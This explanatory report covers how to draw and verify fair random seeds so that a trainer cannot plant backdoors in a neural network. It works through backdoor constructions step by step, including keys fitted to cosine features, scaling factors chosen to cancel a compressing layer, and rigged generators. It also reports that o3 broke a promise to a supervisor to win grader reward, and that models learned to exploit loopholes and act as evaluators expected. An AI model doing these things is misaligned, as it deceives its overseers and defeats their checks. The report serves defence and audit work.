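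The signature and the hashes do not show how NIST produced the bits. An employee could generate Wednesday's pulse a week early and sell it to Snoogle, so the client has to trust a single institution.

The beacon drand spreads this trust over many operators. They share one signing key by Shamir's method, so no operator ever holds the whole key. In each round, every operator uses its share to sign the round's number (and, on some networks, the previous signature). Once enough operators have signed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into the group's signature and check it against a public key. The random value is a hash of this signature.

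The earlier secret-sharing example, in which three servers held the shares 10, 2 and 5 of the secret 7, shows why the operators cannot influence the result. Suppose the round's number hashes to 4, and each server signs by multiplying its share by 4, modulo 11. The partial signatures are 7, 8 and 9. Like the shares, they lie on a line, and any two of them determine the line's value at zero, which is 6, the secret times 4 modulo 11. drand does this with points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to recover a share from a signature.

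Each round therefore has exactly one valid signature, whichever operators contribute to it. According to drand's *Security Model*, the threshold must be more than half of the operators, and attackers who control fewer operators than the threshold learn nothing about future values. Attackers who reach the threshold can compute every future value but cannot change any. An attacker who knocks enough other operators offline can also become the last missing signer, see a value before everyone else and delay its release.

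In December 2026, BLS12-381, the curve that drand uses, came into doubt. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. The next day Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called BLS12-381 "no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen (2026) notes in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* that Buterin relied on unverified rumors.

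Someone who broke the elliptic curve could compute the operators' secret key from their public key and predict every later value. They could not change any value, however, so seeds from earlier rounds would remain sound if the trainer had committed to everything else before the break. Blum's coin flip, if built with a hash function, does not depend on elliptic curves.

### A beacon based on entangled photons

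The University of Colorado's beacon is designed to prove that nobody could have known its bits in advance. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*. A laser at NIST produces pairs of entangled photons and sends them to two stations about 110 meters apart. Each station randomly picks one of two measurement settings and records its result before a signal traveling at the speed of light could arrive from the other station. Over many trials, the results agree more often than any predetermined answers could. The measurements must therefore contain fresh randomness, even if someone tampered with the photon source.

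A run of 15 million trials takes about a minute. The raw results are heavily biased, so the university's computers check that the results contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability and then condense them into 512 nearly uniform bits. The condensing step needs independent random bits, which come from drand.

Relying on physics still requires some trust. Kavuri and colleagues assume that the stations choose their settings independently of the equipment, that the measured times and distances are right, and that the recording devices record accurately and are secure. Someone who controlled those devices could replace the measurements with invented ones.

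In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. An agreement that uses it should specify what happens after a failed attempt, because if an operator could see the result first and falsely report a failure, it would get a second draw.

### Delay functions

Some public draws let anyone contribute. Suppose people can submit strings until noon, and the seed is a hash of all of them. The last contributor can try a million strings, hash each one together with everyone else's, and submit the one that gives the best seed.

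A delay function prevents this by making the seed slow to compute. The standard example turns the submitted strings into a number x, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and repeats this many times. With x = 2 and N = 77, the sequence is 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers does not speed it up. If the calculation takes an hour and the last honest string arrives ten minutes before noon, a cheater has to submit before knowing which seed any string would produce. In a verifiable delay function, whoever does the calculation also produces a short proof that others can check quickly.

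The delay needs a wide safety margin. A cheater whose chip is ten times faster finishes an hour-long delay in six minutes, and can test many strings at once by using many such chips. The scheme also requires that nobody know the factors of N. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip almost all the squarings, because for most starting numbers only the exponent's remainder after division by 60 matters.

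Delay functions also help against servers that refuse to open their commitments. The five colluding servers in the earlier example would have to decide which strings to withhold before they knew any of the 32 possible seeds. Delay functions do not help against drand operators who can predict values months ahead, because those operators have time to compute the function.

### Computing the seed from the training data

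Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a seed that needs no outside service. For training examples d₁ to d_a and a public hash function H, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand),

where ∘ joins strings end to end and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the examples. The trainer sets aside the last examples in this order for testing, so it cannot pick an easy test set.

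A verifier who has the data, or just the hashes of the examples, can recompute the seed and reject the run if the reported starting weights do not match. The trainer therefore need not hand over the data at this stage. The hashes offer limited privacy, though, because someone who knows most of a loan file can guess the rest, hash each guess and see which one matches.

The rule is meant to stop a trainer from lying about its data. Suppose a trainer used forbidden data to produce the final weights W\* and wants to fake a record showing that harmless data produced them. Without the rule, it could claim that training started very close to W\*, or construct examples whose updates push the weights toward W\*. Under the rule, the claimed data determine both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing any example produces an unrelated start and order. The trainer would have to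 keep trying harmless datasets until an honest training run on one of them happened to end at W\*.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take far too many attempts. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10^35 orderings, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument fails for simple linear models, where training reaches nearly the same weights from every start.

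The same sensitivity gives the trainer many seeds to choose from. The number s_rand alone allows 4.3 billion, and removing it would not help much, because the trainer can also vary the data. Choosing whether to change the last bit of one pixel in each of 40 photographs gives about a trillion possible datasets that look identical to a person, each with its own seed. Reordering 20 records can produce another 2.4 × 10^18. The trainer can compute these seeds privately and report only the one it prefers. There are far too few seeds to find weights that fit a cosine key, but there may be enough to find a seed with a more common property.

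### Seeds from a blockchain

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, take the seed from a source that the trainer cannot predict. They design a blockchain that pays participants to train models instead of solving useless puzzles, and set the seed to

φ = Hash(previous block, trainer's identity).

This prevents a participant from submitting a task it has already solved and collecting the reward. The old run went through the data in a different order, so it does not match the new seed. Including the identity also lets a trainer show that a run is its own.

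Editing the data does not change φ, so the trainer cannot get new seeds that way. It could still get them by registering under many names, unless the rules fix its identity beforehand. A block producer may also discard a block that leads to a seed it doesn't want, although it then loses that block's reward.

The more serious gap for backdoors in the starting weights is that φ controls only how the trainer divides the data into batches. The starting weights come from the task's settings, so whoever posts the task could supply backdoored ones. Computing the starting weights from φ too would close this gap.

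### Committing before the seed is known

A sound procedure combines a hash of everything the trainer can choose with a public value that appears later:

1. The trainer and the client fix the architecture, the preparation of the inputs, the code, the settings and the data. The code includes the generator and the order in which its numbers fill the weights.
2. The trainer publishes a hash C of all this in a public log and names a future beacon round.
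3. When the beacon publishes its value R, both parties compute the seed s = H(C ∘ R).
4. The trainer starts training from s.

The log must reliably show when C appeared, or a trainer could wait for R and backdate its choices. Kavuri and colleagues follow a similar order inside their beacon. They publish the parameters of their statistical test before the measurements begin, and commit to the measurements before drand releases the bits used to condense them.

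The order matters even if nobody can influence R. Suppose a client wants a network with a random compressing layer A that has 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs. The seed is fair, but Snoogle learns it before choosing how to scale the inputs. Scaling is a routine step that multiplies each input x_j by a factor c_j before the first layer, so that quantities such as age and income have comparable ranges.

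Snoogle picks a vector z of random plus and minus ones as its key, and looks for factors that satisfy

Σ_j A_ij c_j z_j = 0

for each of the 100 outputs i. With 100 equations and 10,000 unknowns, there are many solutions, and the one closest to no scaling at all has factors that typically differ from 1 by only about 10%. Adding z to an input then leaves the network's output exactly the same, apart from rounding. The first-layer weights are the ones the fair seed produced, yet Snoogle has an even better key than the rigged matrix of Bogdanov and colleagues would have given it.

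In the earlier single-row example, the key (1, 1, 1) nearly cancels against the weights (0.81, −1.27, 0.45), and shrinking the second input by about 0.8% makes it cancel exactly. This method fails if C already contains the scaling factors, because Snoogle then has to choose them before A exists.

Other choices can do similar damage if the trainer can still make them after learning the random numbers. A trainer who can still edit the code could put the negative numbers where they stop the network from learning, as in the attack by Grosse and colleagues. A setting that skips the first k random numbers would give the trainer a new draw for every k. The trainer can also tailor the training data to known starting weights.

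A trainer cannot always commit to all the data in advance. Choi and colleagues say that their rule does not work for online learning, where data arrive during the run, or for reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions generate the data. If the data arrive in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch. A beacon can still supply fair starting weights in these cases, since its value does not depend on the data. The trainer would then commit to the program that generates the data.

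### Rigged generators and steered constants

A fair seed gives no protection if the generator that expands it is rigged. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NIST published as a standard in 2006, uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The generator computes the point rQ from a secret number r and outputs most of the digits of one of that point's coordinates. It then computes rP to get its next secret number. The standard gave values for P and Q but did not show how its designers had chosen them.

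Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the points might know a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person could try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits to recover rQ, and then calculate

d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.

This reveals the next secret number and with it all later outputs. NIST dropped the generator in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness.

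The main danger is a generator whose numbers fit someone's backdoor key whatever the seed. Predictable output matters less, because the seed is public in training. Suppose a generator uses the seed only to pick vectors from a published table of a million "standard normal" vectors. If the table's creator drew them from the pancake distribution, every seed would produce a backdoored cosine network. Under the same lattice assumption, no efficient test of the table would reveal the backdoor. The parties should use a widely studied generator that cryptographers designed for other purposes, such as ChaCha20 or AES in counter mode.

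An explanation of where a constant came from is weaker evidence that it was chosen innocently than it seems. In 2014 Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues generated curves with "verifiably random" procedures, modeled on those that standards bodies use to show that they did not pick a curve's constants for a hidden purpose. The curves still contained the string BADA55, which the researchers had chosen beforehand. They did this by varying details such as the hash function, the starting mathematical constant and how it was written as bits. Six such decisions with ten reasonable options each allow a million procedures, and any one of them looks natural on its own. They estimated that, under plausible rules, a saboteur could steer a standard toward a weakness that only one curve in a million has.

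A trainer who sets the seed to the hash of "loan classifier 2027" or to digits of π can still choose among many seeds by changing the phrase or the position in π. A trainer who picks a beacon pulse after seeing it can do the same, since NIST publishes 525,600 pulses a year. The parties must therefore agree on which pulse to use, and on the exact formula for computing the seed from it, before the beacon publishes that pulse.

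They also have to check that the code uses the whole seed. NumPy's older random number functions accept an ordinary seed of only 32 bits. If the code shortens s to fit, only 4.3 billion sets of starting weights are possible, and a trainer could examine all of them before committing.

### One seed for many models

A regulator could publish a single seed and require every trainer to use it. No trainer could choose its starting weights, but all networks with the same architecture would start out identical, and any layer that training leaves unchanged would stay identical. If 5,000 banks used the same compressing layer, one collision in that layer would work against all of them. An attacker could justify spending 5,000 times as much on the search as they would to attack a single bank, and could start searching before the banks had trained their models.

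Internet encryption has already had this problem. Many web servers used the same few prime numbers to agree on keys. In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues showed that after a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, they could break connections that used it in about a minute each.

The formula s = H(C ∘ R) avoids shared weights, because models with different commitments get different seeds even if they use the same beacon value. Adding a contract number distinguishes contracts that would otherwise have identical commitments.

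A fixed, non-random initialization is the extreme case of sharing, since every network of a given shape starts from the same weights. Anyone can therefore study the sine-wave weights of Fernández-Hernández and colleagues in advance. Regular patterns can also make collisions easy to find. If each row of a layer contains evenly spaced values of a sine wave over a whole number of cycles, such as 0, 1, 0, −1, the weights in each row add up to zero. Adding the same amount to every input, for example by brightening a photograph uniformly, then doesn't change the layer's outputs.

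Training usually changes these weights and breaks the pattern. But if a layer stays untrained, the fixed formula would let anyone find a collision, which nobody knows how to do for a fairly drawn random matrix.

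## Trying many seeds, and what one fair draw tells us

Even a careful protocol may leave the trainer some choice of seed. For example, the trainer can abandon a draw and blame a crash, or vary the 32-bit number that Choi and colleagues' formula leaves free. The danger depends on how rare the trainer's desired outcome is.

### A bound on seed grinding

Suppose a fair seed has probability p of producing some outcome, such as starting weights that fit a particular backdoor key. A trainer who can pick among N fair seeds then gets this outcome with probability at most Np.

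To prove this, let A_i be the event that seed i produces the outcome. However the trainer picks, its chosen seed can produce the outcome only if at least one of the N seeds does. Therefore

Pr(chosen seed produces the outcome) ≤ Pr(A_1 or … or A_N) ≤ Pr(A_1) + … + Pr(A_N) = Np.

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The proof works even if the seeds aren't independent and the trainer has unlimited computing power.

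One refusal gives N = 2, so it can at most double the trainer's chance. A choice of k bits gives N = 2^k, and the bits from separate choices add up. If five colluding servers can each withhold a string, and the trainer also picks a 32-bit number, the total is 37 bits, or about 137 billion seeds. An outcome with probability 10^−20 per seed would still have at most about a one in 700 million chance of occurring.

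The compute needed for grinding depends on when the trainer can see the outcome. To check a property of the starting weights, a trainer only has to expand the seed, so it can go through billions of seeds. One such property is the preference for certain tokens that Li and colleagues found in untrained language models. If the property appears only after training, the trainer has to do a full training run for each seed.

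### Fitting a key by luck

The cosine backdoor needs a key whose inner product with every feature's weight vector is close to a half-integer. In the network of Collins and colleagues, with its 1,200 features, a share of 0.198 of honestly drawn vectors fitted the key to within 1/10. Since honest features are independent, the probability that all 1,200 fit a given key is

0.198^1200 ≈ 10^−844.

(The theoretical rate of exactly 0.2 gives the 10^−839 mentioned earlier.) There are about 10^77 256-bit seeds. If the generator's output behaves like true randomness, even a trainer who could try them all would succeed with probability at most about 10^−767.

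The trainer could instead look at the features first and then search for a key that happens to fit them. There are about 10^42 keys with 10 non-zero coordinates, each written to two decimals, among 64 inputs. The same bound applies to this list, so the chance that at least one key on it fits one fair draw is at most about 10^−802.

A key might also be useful without fitting every feature. On average, a given key fits 238 of the 1,200. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how far such counts stray from their average, the probability that it fits 600 or more is at most about 10^−118, so seed grinding won't work here either.

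### Choosing features after the draw

These odds no longer hold if the trainer may keep or discard features one at a time. The trainer then needs roughly 6,060 fairly drawn vectors (1,200/0.198) to collect 1,200 that fit the key, and an ordinary computer can draw that many in well under a second. A tolerance of 1/1,000 makes the backdoor far more reliable and raises the number of vectors needed to about 600,000, which is still easy to draw.

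This is consistent with the bound. There are about 2^4,345 ways to choose 1,200 vectors out of 6,060, while the odds against a fit are only about 2^2,804 to one. Np is therefore far greater than 1, so the bound imposes no limit.

Pruning gives a trainer this kind of choice. Engineers often remove units from a trained network to make it smaller, so it takes less compute to run. Snoogle could start from a fair draw of 1,200 features, keep the 238 or so that fit its key and retrain the output weights. The starting weights would match the seed, and the smaller network would contain a working backdoor.

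Even an inspector who also saw the discarded features could not detect the selection. Whether a feature fits the key depends only on the number z in the CLWE problem, and that problem is assumed to be hard even for someone who sees z.

Letting the trainer prune a few features is safe. If it may drop any 100 of 1,300, the chance that the remaining 1,200 all fit a given key is still at most about 10^−692.

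The network's width also matters, because with only ten features, a trainer can find a key with ten non-zero coordinates by solving ten linear equations, one per feature, without relying on luck. The 2022 construction therefore requires at least as many features as the key has non-zero coordinates.

Compressing layers have the same weakness. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, 10 outputs and κ = 0.002, a given sign vector nearly cancels in about one of every 625 honestly drawn rows. A trainer who is allowed to choose the rows can therefore collect ten such rows from about 6,250 draws.

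The trainer must therefore commit to the network's width and any pruning rule before it learns the seed. The rule can still depend on the results of training. For example, "remove the 100 features with the smallest output weights" is safe because it leaves the trainer nothing to decide.

### How much honest runs differ

A trainer may also want a property that some honest runs have anyway, such as a weakness on a certain type of input. If a fraction q of honest runs has the property, at least one of N independent runs has it with probability

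1 − (1 − q)^N.

For small values of Nq, this is close to the bound. The table shows how many seeds a trainer would need for an even chance of success:

| Desired outcome | Probability under a fair seed | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|
| A given key fits all 1,200 cosine features | 10^−844 | about 10^844 |
| A given sign vector nearly cancels in all 10 rows of the compressing layer above | about 10^−28 | about 10^28 |
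| A trait of 1 in 1,000 honest runs | 0.001 | 693 |
| A trait of 1 in 10 honest runs | 0.1 | 7 |

Researchers have known about such traits for years. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term "underspecification" for the problem that many different models can do equally well on held-out data, and the seed can determine which of them a run produces. Around the same time, Tom McCoy and two co-authors fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on sentences that swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A trainer with those 100 runs could have delivered either extreme and reported nearly the same test accuracy.

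In more recent work on language models, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by the end of training. Two of their 50 runs were outliers, and these were also the only runs with sudden jumps in training error. At that rate, a trainer would need 17 runs for an even chance of getting an outlier. Measures of gender bias also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models.

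*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models grew more alike during training, then diverged, and only the larger ones later became more alike again. The models agreed less reliably on rare tokens and content words than on common tokens and function words, so a client who tests mostly ordinary text could miss much of the variation.

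Most grammatical skills hardly depend on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds under 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training setup. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but in a tenth of the cases it was above 0.160. The gaps tended to be larger for phenomena that the models had learned less well.

Fine-tuning also adds variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved benchmark results about twice as much as the usual sampling error. An auditor who compares one model from each of two recipes could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the recipe.

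The starting weights account for only part of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights, five in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. A protocol that certifies the starting weights but lets the trainer reshuffle the data therefore leaves the trainer almost as much variation to choose from as one that certifies neither.

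### Restarts and best-of-N selection

Trainers also repeat runs for honest reasons, such as restarting after a hardware failure or a sudden jump in the error, and they often train several models and keep the best. Safety concerns can interrupt training too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in 2026 while it built a monitor for them. It then resumed most of the training but kept some environments paused.

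A client who receives only the final model and its seed cannot tell such restarts from grinding. A trainer who discarded 19 runs because they lacked the weakness it wanted can present the same record as a trainer whose first run succeeded.

Trying many seeds can also defeat an audit. Suppose every model from a recipe has a flaw, and a single fair run has a 10% chance of passing the audit anyway. If the trainer knows the test and can choose from 20 runs, the chance that at least one passes is 88%, and the client then receives a flawed model with a clean report.

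To prevent this, the trainer can number the runs in order and log all of them, including the failures. Run j then gets the seed H(C ∘ R ∘ j), where C is the trainer's commitment and R is the beacon value. The trainer could still compute the first 100 seeds in secret and choose number 57, but to use it, the trainer would have to report 56 failed runs, and the verifier would know that N is 57. A restart from a saved checkpoint with fresh random numbers also counts as a new draw.

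The parties can allow selection without giving the trainer a choice. For example, they can agree beforehand to train five models and deliver the one with the lowest error on a fixed test set. The selection is then part of the recipe, so anyone who wants to know what the recipe usually produces has to repeat the selection as well as the training.

### From a fair draw to the model's behavior

If the trainer could not choose the seed and followed the agreed recipe, the delivered model is a random sample of what the recipe produces, so other runs of the recipe are evidence about it. A trainer who could choose the seed might have delivered a very unusual model.

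Suppose an auditor repeats the recipe n times with fresh seeds and never finds an unwanted trait. With 95% confidence, the share q of runs that have the trait is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 26% for n = 10 and just under 5% for n = 59. Getting below 1% takes 299 runs. If the trainer has three draws instead of one, the limits for the delivered model are up to three times as high.

A client who can test the delivered model for the trait doesn't need the other runs to check for it. Those runs are more useful to a bank that wants to judge a recipe before ordering a model. If 59 banks have used classifiers from the same recipe and data for years without a certain kind of failure, a fair draw also lets the sixtieth bank apply that record to its own classifier.

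Fifty-nine extra runs may cost little for a small loan classifier, but even one is usually too expensive for a large language model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. They cite an earlier group that trained ten versions of a model with 7 billion weights, but ten clean runs rule out only traits with a frequency above 26%.

An auditor can save money by repeating only the last stage of training, but every repeat then starts from the same base model, so the auditor cannot learn whether another base would have turned out differently. Retraining smaller models is also cheaper, but Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that small models vary more between seeds than large ones, so they may be a poor guide to how often a large model would have a trait.

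Repetition also fails if the test rarely reveals the trait. If a test detects the trait in only 1% of the models that have it, 299 runs could all come back clean even if every model had the trait. A fair draw does protect against a hidden property that is extremely rare among seeds, such as a fit to a cosine key, because the draw is unlikely to pick such a seed whether or not anyone can detect the property. It does not protect against a hidden property that most runs share.

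### Traits that come from the recipe

Some traits appear whatever the seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine versions of a 160-million-weight language model, which differed in the overall seed, the data order or the starting weights. On a test involving repeated names, all nine did worse than chance at one stage of training, with an average accuracy of 27.7%, though the size of the dip varied. Because all nine runs showed the dip, we can be 95% confident that at least 72% of runs from this recipe would show it.

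Reinforcement learning can produce lasting traits that nobody intended. In this stage, a grader, usually a program, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for what happens to a trait that the grader ignores. If s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability, the average level T of the trait changes by

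ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's outputs follow a user's hint. If a training step makes these outputs 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen whenever outputs that follow hints score higher on average, even if the grader doesn't reward following hints directly. Training can't make a trait more common in this way if no output shows it.

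Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, using three seeds for each setting. Each training question came with a suggested answer, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training suggestions were right, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. The accuracy of the suggestions, which is part of the training recipe, made the models sycophantic, so a fair seed would not have prevented it.

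A more worrying case is a model that pursues the grader's approval rather than the task its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training and no attacker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an aligned one, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

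Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

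| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to adopt the grader's preferred coding style during the run, although the evidence was mixed on some evaluations. The relative influence of beliefs about users, leadership and the law changed little.

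This method has limits too. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so a negative finding on a new model could simply mean that the documents didn't work. In some of their examples, models also identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators would want.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. Statistically, seeing the trait in one run rules out only the possibility that fewer than 5% of runs would develop it. Repeating the run with new seeds would show how much of the result was luck, but would be enormously expensive.

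There are other reasons to suspect the recipe. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four kinds of environment with loopholes and found that they often learned to exploit them without being told to. *Physics of RL* analyzes a toy mathematical model where reward-seeking starts out very unlikely. If the training tasks are varied enough, it still dominates by the end, because a strategy that works on every task gets reinforced on all of them. If real training works like this, nearly every seed would lead to reward-seeking.

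But not every recipe that uses reinforcement learning produces the trait. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this stage, and found no such effect. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the different results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If those pressures explain the difference, a client worried about reward-seeking would gain more from changing the tasks or the grader than from choosing any particular seed.

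## Proving that the run used the agreed seed

A fair seed protects the client only if the trainer uses it. Snoogle could take part in the draw, sign the result and then train from starting weights it had already prepared. The verifier must confirm that the run began with the weights the seed determines and that every later step followed the agreed procedure. It can check the starting weights exactly with very little computation. The later steps are much harder to check because the obvious method is to repeat the whole run.

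### From the seed to the starting weights

An agreed program turns the seed into weights. First a generator such as ChaCha20 expands the seed into a stream of bits. It uses only whole numbers, so every computer that runs it correctly gets the same stream. The program then reads the bits as fractions between 0 and 1 and converts pairs of them, u₁ and u₂, into normally distributed numbers with the Box–Muller formula:

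z = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂).

If u₁ is 0.5 and u₂ is 0.125, z is about 0.833. For a layer with 64 inputs, He's recipe multiplies this by √(2/64), which gives a weight of 0.147. The program then rounds the weight to the network's storage format.

Two machines may get different last digits for the same logarithm or cosine, so the parties have to agree on the exact software. The outputs of ordinary library functions can differ by much more than the last digits. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) gave the same seed to one random-number function on five types of graphics processor (GPU) in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The numbers were identical as long as the program requested at most 40,960 at a time, but at 40,961 an older GPU began to produce different ones.

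Recomputing the starting weights takes very little computation. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 50 billion per weight over the whole run, whereas drawing a weight takes perhaps a hundred. The verifier therefore needs about one 500-millionth as much computation as training.

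The recomputed and reported weights must match exactly. Suppose Snoogle's cosine key has 500 non-zero coordinates, each equal to 2 or −2. The inner product of a fairly drawn feature with this key is on average 0.25 from the nearest half-integer. Snoogle can close that gap by changing each of the 500 weights by 0.00025, because 500 × 2 × 0.00025 = 0.25. A verifier who only checked that the weights agree to three decimals would accept a working backdoor.

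Rounding gives Snoogle similar freedom. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If Snoogle may choose whether to round each weight up or down, it can close the gap by reversing a few dozen of those choices. The agreement should therefore require rounding to the nearest value.

If training leaves a layer unchanged, the verifier can compare the seed's output with that layer in the finished network, without any record of the training. This shows that the trainer did not rig the random layer of a cosine or compressing network, but it does not cover the trained part. A trainer who could freely set a cosine network's output weights could make them tiny for every feature that does not fit the trainer's key, which has the same effect as pruning those features.

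### The other random draws

The starting weights are only one of the draws that the trainer could manipulate. The agreement should also derive these from the seed:

- the phases of cosine features, and the starting weights of any parts added for fine-tuning;
- the split between training and test examples, and the order of the batches in every pass through the data;
- the dropout choices at each step;
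- the random changes in augmentation, and any noise added to the inputs;
- the choices a language model makes when it samples outputs during reinforcement learning;
- random rounding, which some low-precision training uses.

Any draw left out gives the trainer a choice. For a layer of 4,096 units, dropout alone takes 4,096 random decisions per example.

The parties can give each draw its own seed by hashing the main seed s with a label. For example, H(s ∘ "dropout" ∘ 5000) would be the seed for dropout at step 5,000. The verifier can then repeat that step without generating the random numbers for earlier steps.

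### Training transcripts and partial repetition

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to help developers prove that a disputed model was theirs. The developer keeps a training transcript that includes the weights saved every k steps. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, summarizes the check. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. It then picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the k steps between them and accepts the result if

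‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε,

where W′ stands for the verifier's own weights and ε is a tolerance for differences between runs.

The freely chosen start was a weakness because a thief who has a model's final weights W\* can choose starting weights very close to W\* and invent a short run between them. Rui Zhang and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2022. Tests for randomness do not stop it, because they are loose enough that a thief can pass them and still pick a convenient start. Attackers could also exploit the choice of steps to repeat, because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the 2021 verifier checked the largest updates, so a forger only had to keep the false ones small.

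Choi and colleagues replace the test for randomness with recomputing the initial weights from a seed derived from the data, so the thief can no longer design those weights. The trainer still picks the 32-bit number in the seed formula, but a beacon value published after the trainer's commitment could replace it.

Shavit describes another trick, in which a trainer reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" with the previous run's final weights. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known generator and a short seed. This rules out handcrafted weights, but the trainer still chooses the seed, so the parties also need a fair way to draw it.

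Language models briefly memorize the examples they have just trained on, and Choi and colleagues use this to check the rest of the run with little compute. They measure memorization of an example by subtracting the model's error on it from the model's average error on held-out data. This difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the trainer used the example. The verifier samples 1% of the examples in each segment, the stretch between two checkpoints, and counts how many have a jump larger than the median for all training data. If the trainer did not use the claimed order, about half should exceed that median. A count of 70 or more out of 100 would then occur by chance only about once in 25,000 times.

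This takes four error measurements for every sampled example, each using about a third of the compute of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. Repeating suspicious segments adds to this.

A trainer might begin the transcript with the fair starting weights and then switch to checkpoints from a different run. Choi and colleagues simulated this by joining two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before it. Filling the gap with averages of the two networks hid the jump, but those averages failed the memorization test because they didn't come from training.

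Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor. Rerunning random segments of training helps only if the trainer cheated in many of them. If one of 1,000 segments is false and the verifier reruns ten, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one.

For very large runs, Shavit adds evidence from the hardware. The chips' built-in software would copy the weights in memory at random times and store a hash of each copy. The trainer would later have to produce a transcript that accounts for every hash. A trainer who secretly trained a second network from rigged weights on monitored chips would leave hashes that the official transcript cannot account for. To protect trade secrets, the comparison would run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Shavit describes this as a design with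 open problems, and none of the known transcript checks has been proven secure.

### Repeating a run on different hardware

Two honest runs with the same seed can end with different weights, because computers round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, since each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, and training magnifies the resulting differences over many steps.

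Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences between results on three types of GPU. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which erases most differences. Two nearly equal results can still round differently if they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, to four decimals, 0.12344999 rounds to 0.1234 and 0.12345001 rounds to 0.1235. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

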